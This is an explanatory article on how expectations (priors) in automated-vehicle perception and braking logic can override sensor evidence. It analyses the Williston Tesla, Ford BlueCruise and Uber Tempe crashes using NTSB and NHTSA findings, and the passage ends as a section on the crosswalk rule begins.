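# When expectation overrides evidence: perception failures in automated vehicles and robots

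## When expectations outweigh what the sensors report

Automated vehicles and robots act on an estimate of what is around them, where it is and what it will do next. Part of that estimate comes from the current data of cameras, radar and other sensors. The rest comes from expectations, which statisticians call priors, about what is likely before the system weighs those data. For example, an object in a traffic lane is usually a vehicle, and a stationary metal object is usually a sign or a bridge. Priors improve the estimate most of the time, but they can cause errors in atypical scenes, when the system settles on the usual interpretation even though its sensors have picked up good evidence that the scene is unusual.

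In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*. A prior-dominated failure is an error of this type, in which the system errs in the direction of its prior even though usable contrary evidence has reached it. Investigators rarely use the phrase, so applying it to a crash means interpreting their findings, and that interpretation needs its own justification.

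### From sensor data to movement

For about two decades, developers built automated vehicles as a chain of separate modules running from sensing to control (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). The sensors provide different information. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo says that lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, captures precise three-dimensional shape. Cameras add the colour of traffic lights and the text on signs, and radar adds speed and keeps working through rain, fog and dust.

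Detection then separates objects from their background, and classification gives each object a label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". Tracking links the detections of each object over time, which yields its speed and heading. Prediction extends that track several seconds into the future. Planning chooses a path that avoids the predicted ones, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many systems also compare what they sense with a detailed stored map, both to find their own position and to reduce the perception software's workload.

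Expectation can enter at any of these links, and early errors carry through to later ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe this propagation of errors as a basic weakness of the chain. For example, the prediction module uses an object's label to decide how the object is likely to move, so a wrong label gives it a wrong prior.

Newer systems merge the links into an end-to-end model, which takes in sensor data and produces a path or control commands, and which developers train as a whole. The model still has internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, defines such systems as end-to-end because their learned parts are coupled around the final driving behaviour. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, while a vision-language-action model (VLA)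 takes images and an instruction and produces actions. Hu and colleagues write the VLA as a = H(F(x)), where x is the inputs (images, lidar points, the instruction, the vehicle's own speed), F is a VLM that condenses them into an internal representation, and H is an "action head" that converts the representation into a path or into steering and braking values. In some designs the VLM issues the actions itself, and in others it only guides a faster conventional planner that does the driving.

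Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions while a VLM interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's path. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control. A separate layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's similar arrangement for robots, which pairs a VLA that moves the robot's body with a VLM that plans the steps of a task and tracks progress.

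Merging the links into one model that goes directly from pixels to steering makes failures harder to investigate, because the model doesn't leave the old chain's record of labels, tracks and predictions. An engineer can search that record for the entry where an assumption displaced a measurement. Waymo's design keeps explicit objects and road elements alongside its learned representations, partly so that the validation layer can check them.

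### Why systems need priors, and where they keep them

Sensor data almost always have more than one possible cause. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, a review of research on human vision, illustrate this with a drawing of a cylinder. The same curved line fits a strongly curved cylinder seen from high up, a flatter one seen from lower down, and a hollow one seen from another viewpoint. An observer cannot tell from the image alone which is correct, but one who prefers convex objects seen from above will pick one interpretation and usually be right. Kersten and colleagues add that an ideal observer, one who uses all the information as well as possible, gets the best results on average but still "sees" illusions in particular cases. A single error in the direction of a prior, even one that leads to a crash, therefore does not prove that the prior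 was badly chosen.

Some priors are rules that engineers write by hand. Radar can detect stationary objects, but *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) notes that systems often disregard those detections, especially when the object has not previously moved, because overhead structures would otherwise trigger the brakes. The rule amounts to an assumption that a motionless return is harmless. A stored map is also a set of expectations, in this case about one place. Waymo calls its maps a powerful "prior", but treats them as an additional input and updates them continuously.

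Training data also store expectations. A model trained on ten thousand cars for every overturned trailer learns that proportion, whether or not anyone intended it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives an extreme case. When every class but one is rare, C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees, often cuts its tree back to a single node that assigns every example to the common class. Driving models that learn by copying recorded human drivers face a milder form of this problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that relevant examples of rare events are sparse or missing, and that the recorded drivers may themselves have reacted inconsistently. Developers respond with a second stage of training on collected and simulated rare cases, which deliberately changes the proportions. Waymo argues for letting data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine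 what is relevant. This removes the hand-written rule but leaves the frequencies in the data, which are harder to read than a line of code.

The newest store is a pretrained model's general knowledge. A VLM has learned from a huge amount of text and images that strawberries are red and dogs have four legs, and it applies this knowledge to every scene a vehicle or robot encounters. The system often needs such knowledge, as in Waymo's example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so geometry alone would permit driving past, but the VLM's knowledge of fires prompts a detour. General knowledge can also mislead the system when the object in view is an exception to it.

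### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule states how evidence should change an expectation. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable two explanations are before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence, and is the probability of the sensor reading if there is a vehicle divided by the probability of that reading if there is none. The posterior odds compare the two explanations after the evidence is included. Odds of o correspond to a probability p = o / (1 + o).

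A decision to brake also depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derive the rule for collision alarms. Not braking has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, C_miss. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, C_false. Braking is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

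In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car approaches a stationary object. At that range, one stationary return comes from a vehicle for every 1,000 that come from signs, bridges or drain covers, so the prior odds of a vehicle are 1 to 1,000. The camera software then reports a vehicle-like shape, which it is 50 times as likely to do when a vehicle is there as when none is. The odds rise to 50 to 1,000, and the probability that the object is a vehicle is about 0.05. If the lidar independently gives evidence of the same strength, the odds rise by another factor of 50, to 2.5 to 1, and the probability is about 0.71.

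| Evidence so far | Odds of a vehicle | p | A miss costs 10 times a false alarm (threshold 0.09) | A miss costs 100 times a false alarm (threshold 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | Do not brake | Do not brake |
| Camera | 1 to 20 | 0.05 | Do not brake | Brake |
| Camera and lidar | 2.5 to 1 | 0.71 | Brake | Brake |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio Motro and colleagues mention as an illustration, the car brakes only when both sensors report a vehicle. One in every 21 reports from the camera alone is a real vehicle, and the car will not brake for it. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the camera's report is enough, and the car brakes needlessly 20 times for each real vehicle. Elkan makes the general point that it can be right to act as if something were true even when it is probably false.

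The second factor of 50 holds only if the lidar's errors are independent of the camera's. If the same odd-shaped sign fools both, the lidar adds little, and a calculation that assumes independence produces far too much confidence. In the example, however, the lidar doesn't need the full factor of 50, because anything that more than doubles the odds takes p over the threshold of 0.09. A rule that excludes a possibility outright sets the prior odds to zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Unlike a strong expectation, such a rule cannot be outweighed by any amount of good sensor data.

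Developers of automatic emergency braking (AEB), a function that brakes by itself when it judges a collision imminent, must choose how certain the system should be before it brakes. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that they set this threshold high to limit false alarms, because a sudden stop at speed is frightening and can cause a collision from behind. As a result, the system misses more hazards. The paper proposes earlier and gentler braking, which makes false alarms less harmful and so permits a lower threshold.

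Recent tests show how differently emergency brakes can balance false alarms against missed collisions. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving challenge. A first version of its brake acted at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 sampled runs that contained no collision. The challenge's scoring did little to discourage caution, since a car that stopped and was hit from behind did not forfeit its score for the scene. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports the opposite balance for a last-resort brake against crossing traffic. That brake gave false alarms in about 1.1% of 71,497 trials that needed no braking and issued no brake command in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. Its designers accept the misses because they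 expect the main driving system to deal first with any crossing vehicle that stays visible for several scans.

### Telling a prior-dominated failure from other failures

Three tests help to decide whether an error deserves the name.

**Usable evidence reached the system.** The logged data must have been good enough for a competent observer or better software to reach the right answer. This excludes sensor failure. If low sun blinds a camera or a lorry hides a pedestrian from every sensor, the system has only its prior, and relying on it is not a weighting error.

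**The error matched the prior.** A system that lacks the skill to interpret a scene should make scattered mistakes, whereas one that overweights its prior keeps giving the expected answer. Counting tasks are a convenient way to check for this. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found that 77% of VLMs' wrong counts on altered images were the object's normal number. A single crash provides only one error, so a match with the prior is weaker evidence there unless investigators can also identify the rule or the gap in the data behind it.

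**Changing the prior while holding the input fixed changes the result.** This is the most demanding and most informative of the tests. Elkan proves how a probability should change when only the base rate changes. In odds form, the posterior odds change by the same factor as the prior odds. If the car in the invented example is on a stretch where stopped vehicles are ten times as common, the same camera report gives p of about 0.33 instead of 0.05, and the car brakes. When the prior comes from a hand-written rule, the developer can test its effect by deleting the rule and replaying the log. The test is less clean for a prior learned from training data, because retraining on a different mix may also change what the model can recognise.

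When a model's expectations come from pretraining, researchers can intervene on them inside the model. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, showed three VLMs pictures that contradict common knowledge about an object's colour or relative size. For a blue strawberry, they asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour most strawberries are. They recorded the average difference between the model's internal states under the two questions, then added it back while the model processed one of these pictures. This moved 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from common knowledge to what the picture showed. The intervention did not change the picture, so the evidence must have been available all along. But it may have altered more than the prior, because the added signal came from a contrast between two questions and may partly have changed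 which question the model was answering.

The same experiment suggests that priors don't explain every error. When asked about "this" object, all three models were more than 80% accurate even on the altered pictures. Their larger weakness was relying too much on the picture. When shown a blue strawberry and asked about the color of most strawberries, they often answered from the picture instead of from what they correctly knew.

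Correct perception followed by a bad decision is the hardest alternative to exclude. The braking rule can also be written so that the car brakes when prior odds × likelihood ratio × (C_miss / C_false) is greater than 1. In the invented example, the car that ignores the camera would have braked if its designers had set either the prior or C_miss slightly more than twice as high. Both changes produce the same outward behavior, so an investigator can distinguish an estimate that was too low from a threshold that was too high only if the system recorded its estimate, or if the developer is willing to rerun the software with one of the two changed.

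## Braking only for objects that look and move as expected

Carmakers developed automatic emergency braking mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, so its designers had in mind the rear of a vehicle travelling in the same lane and direction. Three fatal crashes in the United States involved different targets. In 2016, a car hit the side of a trailer crossing the road near Williston, Florida. In 2024, cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia hit other cars that had stopped in the lanes of fast highways at night. In each crash, the striking car was in partial automation, and neither the automation nor the driver braked.

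The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and looks for defects, examined the Williston crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the probable causes of crashes and recommends changes, examined all three crashes. Both agencies documented design rules that work as priors, though neither describes the crashes in those terms.

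### A trailer seen from the side

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was heading east on a divided highway near Williston when an oncoming lorry turned left across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph and went underneath, which tore off the car's roof and killed its driver. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, was steering and controlling the speed. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports no record that the software had identified the lorry as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

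According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the regulator's defect investigation, the car would brake by itself only if its camera and radar agreed. The camera used a Mobileye chip that classified objects with the help of a large dataset of images of the backs of vehicles. The radar's designers had assumed a vehicle moving along the same line as the car. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in the camera's dataset, and a trailer moving across the road did not fit the motion the radar was meant to detect.

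Requiring two sensors to agree can prevent most false alarms with only a small loss in detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that camera and radar each detect 95% of cars seen from behind, and that each mistakes 1% of harmless objects for a vehicle. If their errors are independent, the agreement rule cuts false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless objects to 1 in 10,000, and the car still brakes for about 90% of the real vehicles. The rule works much less well when one sensor rarely recognises an object. If the camera recognises only 5% of trailers seen from the side, the car will brake for at most 5% of them, even if the radar detects every one. In a Bayesian calculation, a strong enough radar reading could make up for an uncertain camera result, but the agreement rule prevents this because it requires both sensors to detect the object.

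The rear-view dataset can't be the whole explanation, because Tesla's car had another way to trigger automatic braking. The NTSB found that, with cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected in the car's path but could not classify, as long as the radar detected it too. In a statement reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system*, Tesla described the trigger as any interruption of the "ground plane" (the road surface ahead) that matched a consistent radar signature. A trailer that rides high may leave much of that surface visible underneath, which would make the trigger less likely to activate.

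Tesla gave more than one reason why the car did not brake. It first said publicly that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky", as quoted in Traffic Technology Today. Tesla's statement in Electrek adds that the trailer's radar signature would have looked very similar to an overhead sign's. The Jordan Times reported a since-deleted tweet in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the radar "tunes out" such signs to keep the car from stopping for no reason.

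These accounts describe different kinds of failure. If the white panel had too little contrast against the pale sky, the camera had no usable evidence to misjudge. In the radar account, the system did receive evidence, a return resembling that of a sign, but discounted it on the assumption that such returns are harmless. Nobody can now check what the camera captured, because the images that the NTSB recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event. A witness told investigators that sun glare was not a problem, and the car was heading east in the late afternoon, with the sun behind it. Even without glare, though, a sunlit white trailer can be hard to distinguish from a bright sky.

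NHTSA found no defect in the system's design or performance, and no incident in which it had failed to perform as designed. The agency compared the system with the rest of the industry, and none of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed had designed emergency brakes for crossing vehicles through the 2016 model year. On a test track, a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided a collision in most rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing ahead. The finding of no defect is compatible with a prior-dominated failure, because a system can perform as designed when the expectation is part of the design. NHTSA also wrote that closing the case did not mean it had found that no safety-related defect existed.

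The industry had considered crossing vehicles and set them aside. An NHTSA-sponsored project that began in 2007 tried crossing tests, and its engineers concluded in 2011 that no system could respond to them reliably. The target was in view so briefly that systems usually recognised it very late or not at all, and braking for such targets risked more false alarms. Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the Williston crash, because NHTSA calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds, or about 760 feet at 74 mph.

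The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. During 37 minutes of Autopilot driving on that trip, the car sensed the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The board did not list the sensors or the braking rules as a cause.

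The Williston crash meets only part of the standard for a prior-dominated failure. Usable evidence probably reached the radar, but the support for this is Tesla's own statement, because the log contains no detection. The error matched the prior, and investigators identified the rules behind it. This match is less informative for a braking system than for a counting task, because a braking system that fails for any reason does nothing, which is also the response the prior favours. The outcome therefore doesn't show whether the system overweighted its expectation or simply lacked the skill.

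Nobody has published a rerun of the crash data with the prior changed. The closest substitute is a September 2016 software update that gave the radar more influence over braking. Musk said the update would "very likely" have prevented the death, according to Fortune (2016). That is a manufacturer's estimate, and the update altered more than the prior because it also changed how the software processed radar data. The evidence supports the claim that the design made braking for a crossing trailer unlikely, however clearly one of the sensors detected it, but gives much weaker support to any account of what the software did with this particular trailer.

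### A rule against slowing for vehicles that have never moved

Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in BlueCruise not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). BlueCruise is a partial automation system that steers automatically and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Its cruise control holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic.

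Ford counts a vehicle as "stationary" only if the car's sensors have never interpreted it as moving. The cruise control can still respond to a car ahead that brakes to a halt while the sensors are tracking it, but it will not slow for one that broke down before the sensors picked it up. The rule uses past movement to identify vehicles, on the assumption that an object the sensors have never registered as moving is probably a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment. The 65 mph limit is not in the owner's manual.

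The rule did not apply to the emergency brake, which needed the highest level of confidence, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, from camera and radar data combined. Ford's collision warning, by contrast, could act on radar alone when the object was moving. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they would not expect systems of this generation to reach sufficient confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night, as in the two crashes.

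Cruise control, the gentler function, has the stricter rule even though needless braking does less harm when it is gentle. Gentle braking has to start much farther from the object. A car travelling at 74 mph needs about 180 feet to stop at a deceleration of 1 g, which is close to the limit on a dry road, but about 610 feet at 0.3 g. Ford told the NTSB that the sensors are more likely to select the wrong target at long range, so cruise control would have to decide whether to brake while the data were still poor.

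Ford wanted to prevent phantom braking, in which a car slows abruptly for a hazard that is not there and endangers the traffic around it. The worry is common in the industry. NHTSA noted that the object classifiers in the Tesla and comparable cars were also designed to avoid phantom braking, and for the same reason Uber's engineers had built a one-second braking delay into the test car that crashed in Tempe. Tesla's example, reported by Fortune (2016), was that the bottom of a soda can on the road can appear on radar as a large and dangerous object.

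The mechanism behind phantom braking is well understood, but there is much less evidence of how often it happens or how much harm it does. The NTSB report contains no estimate of how often Ford's cruise control would brake needlessly without the rule, and no count of collisions or injuries from needless braking. The false-alarm rates in the previous section came from simulations of other systems, so they don't apply to Ford's cars.

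Doecke and colleagues (2020), whose analysis of US crash data the NTSB cites, put the probability of serious or fatal injury at about 76% in a rear-end collision with an impact speed of 74 mph. That figure partly measures the harm of missing a vehicle. Without a similar figure for false alarms, outsiders cannot tell whether 65 mph was a sensible cut-off, or whether Ford needed a complete exclusion instead of requiring stronger evidence before braking.

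Tesla's 2016 update included a method that could measure how often a car would brake for nothing, without putting anyone at risk. According to Fortune, Tesla's cars would at first record radar detections without acting on them and upload them to a central database. Tesla would use the data to build a "whitelist" of signs and bridges that look threatening on radar but are harmless. It would let the radar trigger the brakes only when the data showed that false braking would be rare. Because the whitelist covers particular objects, the car does not have to assume that all stationary metal is harmless, and it can still respond to a stationary object that is not on the list.

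### Two collisions with stopped cars at night

In both BlueCruise crashes, the car was exceeding Ford's 65 mph limit. At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. The Honda's driver died. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down, according to the police, and the Elantra's driver had stopped to help. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

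The NTSB listed the Ford drivers' behaviour first among the causes. In San Antonio the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and his final glance at the road before impact lasted 0.2 seconds. In Philadelphia the driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, against a legal limit of 0.08. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment, she was probably using her phone, and she was driving 27 mph over the speed limit through roadworks. The board attributed both drivers' distraction partly to overreliance on BlueCruise, which the NTSB (2026) mentioned in the headline of its news release. Ford's driver-monitoring software classified both drivers as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

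The NTSB listed Ford's technology only as a contributing factor, and for a different reason in each crash. In San Antonio, it cited the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary Honda. It also noted that the Honda may have stopped because its driver was heavily drunk. In Philadelphia, it cited the car's speed and Ford's failure to tie its speed-limiting function to BlueCruise, but not the sensors or the braking logic.

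Under partial automation, the driver is supposed to catch what the system misses, but drivers can also miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB observed that sparse traffic at that hour in San Antonio would have led drivers to expect a clear road. It cited an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) in which people given brief views of driving scenes missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials when only 1% of the scenes contained one. A human supervisor is therefore not a fully independent check, because drivers are also poorly prepared for the rare scenes that the software discounts. An attentive driver could still avoid the stopped vehicles. In both cities, a driver ahead of the Ford had steered around them, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier.

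Viewing conditions in San Antonio were good. The road was straight and lit, the line of sight was about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. The NTSB also ruled out the possibility that a car in front had hidden the Honda until the last moment. The module that should have stored the sensor detections and camera images recorded nothing about the crash, perhaps because it lost power. Data from other modules show only that emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it.

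This leaves two explanations. The sensors may have detected the Honda in time, and Ford's rule may then have kept the cruise control from slowing, which would be a very clear prior-dominated failure. Or the sensors may never have produced a usable detection, leaving the rule nothing to suppress. The cruise control would not have slowed in either case, so we cannot tell from the outcome which happened.

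The Philadelphia car did save its last two seconds of data, at 0.2-second intervals. The distances to the Elantra in the table are approximate, and those in the first two rows are calculated from the Ford's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the stopped Elantra | Combined camera and radar result | Confidence (5 needed to brake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | 210 to 190 feet | A moving car, 233 feet ahead and about 15 feet to the right | 0 |
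| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | 165 to 60 feet | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.2 seconds | 50 to 25 feet | A stationary vehicle in the lane | 0 |

The moving car was probably the one that had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. The NTSB places it in the next lane and slightly beyond the Elantra, so by then it was no longer blocking the view. For more than a second after that, the combined data contained no vehicle, even though the Elantra was unobstructed. Yet the forward camera had captured the Elantra, which appears about 100 feet away in an image saved one second before impact. The saved copy measures only 120 by 160 pixels, but investigators could make out the car and the apparent shape of a person beside it.

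The system detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact but did not brake. The camera software had detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks that the detection came from the radar, and that the system may not have treated a radar-only signal as sufficient. This resembles the sensor veto at Williston, but it made little difference so close to impact. Assuming 1 g of braking after a 0.2-second delay, a command at 0.4 seconds would have lowered the impact speed by only about 6 mph. The same command one second before impact, when the saved image already showed the car, would have lowered it from 71 mph to about 50. The more serious failure was that the system did not detect the car at all between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact.

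An expectation that obstacles will be moving may explain that gap, since many systems disregard radar returns from objects that have not moved. Sensor limits could also explain it. The Elantra stood on a poorly lit curve beside a steel barrier, which could have interfered with the radar, and the camera image from two seconds before impact shows only distant lights or reflectors. The NTSB did not determine why detection came so late. The module stores data only about the vehicle directly ahead, so investigators could not tell whether the software had detected the Elantra earlier and classified it as roadside clutter.

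The module recorded a confidence of 0 for the Elantra, which would fail any threshold above 0, so lowering the requirement from 5 to 3 would have made no difference. This suggests that the system's estimate was too low, not that its braking threshold was too high. But the module also recorded 0 for the moving car and for the empty lane, so the figure may be a default value and not an assessment of the Elantra.

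Replaying the sensor data from each crash without the stationary-vehicle rule would show whether the rule made a difference, but no such data are available for San Antonio. In Philadelphia, a recorded detection could have influenced the cruise control for only 0.4 seconds, so removing the rule alone would probably have changed little. Track tests could provide some of the missing evidence, but the NTSB did not test how systems of this generation handle stationary vehicles at highway speed in the dark. Consumer testing programmes did not cover this either. When Ford built these cars, the main American and European programmes tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle only up to about 50 mph.

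### What the new braking standard will require

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) has since set a minimum performance for this situation. The US standard it created, FMVSS 127, requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. According to the NTSB's summary, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one, at speeds up to 62 mph. From there up to 90.1 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car. The requirements also apply at night with low-beam headlights. The car must also avoid hitting pedestrians at speeds up to 45.4 mph.

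This standard would require a car travelling at 45 mph, the speed limit in the Philadelphia crash, to stop before hitting the Elantra. At the speeds the two Fords were travelling, it would require the car only to start braking. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph, braking at 1 g after a 0.2-second build-up, must start braking at least 146 feet away to avoid a stationary vehicle. It also calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, braking equally hard from the same distance, would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph.

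The reduction is large because braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed:

impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × distance

Braking that just stops a car from 62 mph lowers the square of its speed by 62². With the same braking, a car starting at 74 mph would hit at √(74² − 62²), or about 40 mph, close to the board's more detailed figure. In the crash data the NTSB cites, the probability of serious or fatal injury is less than 1% at 39 mph and 76% at 74 mph.

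This benefit depends on early detection. At 74 mph a car covers 146 feet in 1.3 seconds, and the Philadelphia car first registered the Elantra at 49 feet. To comply, manufacturers will need systems that recognise a stationary vehicle from about three times as far away. A system that treats every motionless object as a sign until it is almost too late to brake will not comply just by accepting weaker evidence at that point. The NTSB called the benefit above 62 mph speculative, because a car could meet the standard at those speeds by braking late or lightly.

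The compliance date for most vehicles, 1 September 2029, is also in doubt. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified some technical requirements and denied petitioners' other requested changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. On 23 March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The 2029 date stands unless the department adopts that change.

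FMVSS 127 covers emergency braking and collision warnings, so Ford could meet it and keep its cruise-control rule for stationary vehicles. In its letter to Ford, the NTSB (2026) asked for better driver monitoring, emergency braking that stays on whenever BlueCruise is active, and tighter limits on speeding, but it did not ask the company to drop the rule. The standard's vehicle tests also keep to the industry's original idea of a target. They cover a vehicle ahead that is stopped, moving more slowly or slowing down, but not one that crosses the road side-on, as the trailer did at Williston.

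## Predicting movement from an object's label

Emergency brakes respond mainly to what is in the way now, but an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within set conditions, must also predict where everything nearby will be in a few seconds. An object's label helps with that prediction, because most vehicles keep to their lanes and most cyclists ride with the traffic. But the label may be wrong, and even a correctly labelled object can move in an unusual way for its type.

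The Tempe crash is unusually well documented because Uber gave investigators a record of the labels and paths its software had assigned. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving north on Mill Avenue in the right-hand of two through lanes at 45 mph, the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the car's left, about 380 feet before the next crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. The car hit her at 39 mph. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

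### How a label became a path

Uber's software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software then assigned the object a goal based on its label. For example, an object labelled "vehicle" in a travel lane usually received the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, the positions already recorded for it, to predict several possible paths.

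The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history. In the crash log, it usually predicted at first that a relabelled object would stay still. The NTSB does not explain why Uber's engineers made the software discard the history. It may have been a precaution, since a changed label can mean that the tracker has confused two objects, and the old positions would then give a false speed.

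Suppose the odds that an object in a lane is crossing the road start at 1 to 1,000, and each half-second of sideways movement multiplies them by 10. After two seconds, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of crossing. But if the label changes every second and the calculation restarts each time, the odds never rise above 1 to 10, however long the object keeps moving sideways.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the log in the NTSB's final report. The first label came from the radar and all the others from the lidar.

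| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Vehicle | None | Estimated her speed |
| 5.2 seconds | Other | Stationary | – |
| 4.2 seconds | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 seconds | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car's | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 seconds | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating | – |
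| 2.6 seconds | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 seconds | Bicycle | Along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 seconds | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer to the right of her |
| 1.2 seconds | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 seconds | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

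The sensors had supplied enough information to predict the crossing. The woman was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, judging by the road widths in the NTSB report, so she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. Continuing in a straight line at that pace, she would have reached the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar detected her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. A prediction based on her past positions, without any label, would have been nearly exact while the car was still 243 feet away.

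The car could have stopped in that distance. Uber limited braking to 0.71 g and limited how quickly the braking force could increase. Within those limits, the car needed about 140 feet to stop from 45 mph.

The discarded history explains only part of the error. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software could use a full second of movement, in which she walked about 6 feet sideways. Yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to the history, even when it kept that history, although the NTSB cautions that path prediction depended on more factors than the log lists. That second was also the car's last chance to stop within its limits, because it went from about 155 feet away to about 90.

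At 1.5 seconds the label changed back to "other". The software treated her as stationary and planned to pass on her right, the direction she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible. The software recognised the emergency because she was already in the car's lane. It still had not predicted that she would cross, and its latest prediction was that she would ride along the lane ahead of the car.

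The labels were scattered among three wrong answers, which suggests that the classifier could not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The predicted paths were much more uniform, and after the radar's first detection every one was either stationary or along a lane. The case for calling Tempe a prior-dominated failure therefore rests on the prediction of her movement, where the system had a usable record of her walking but relied instead on assumptions about how vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects behave. The NTSB did not describe the failure this way, but found that Uber had not adequately managed the expected risk of its system's limitations, including its inability to classify her correctly and predict her path.

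### What the crosswalk rule did

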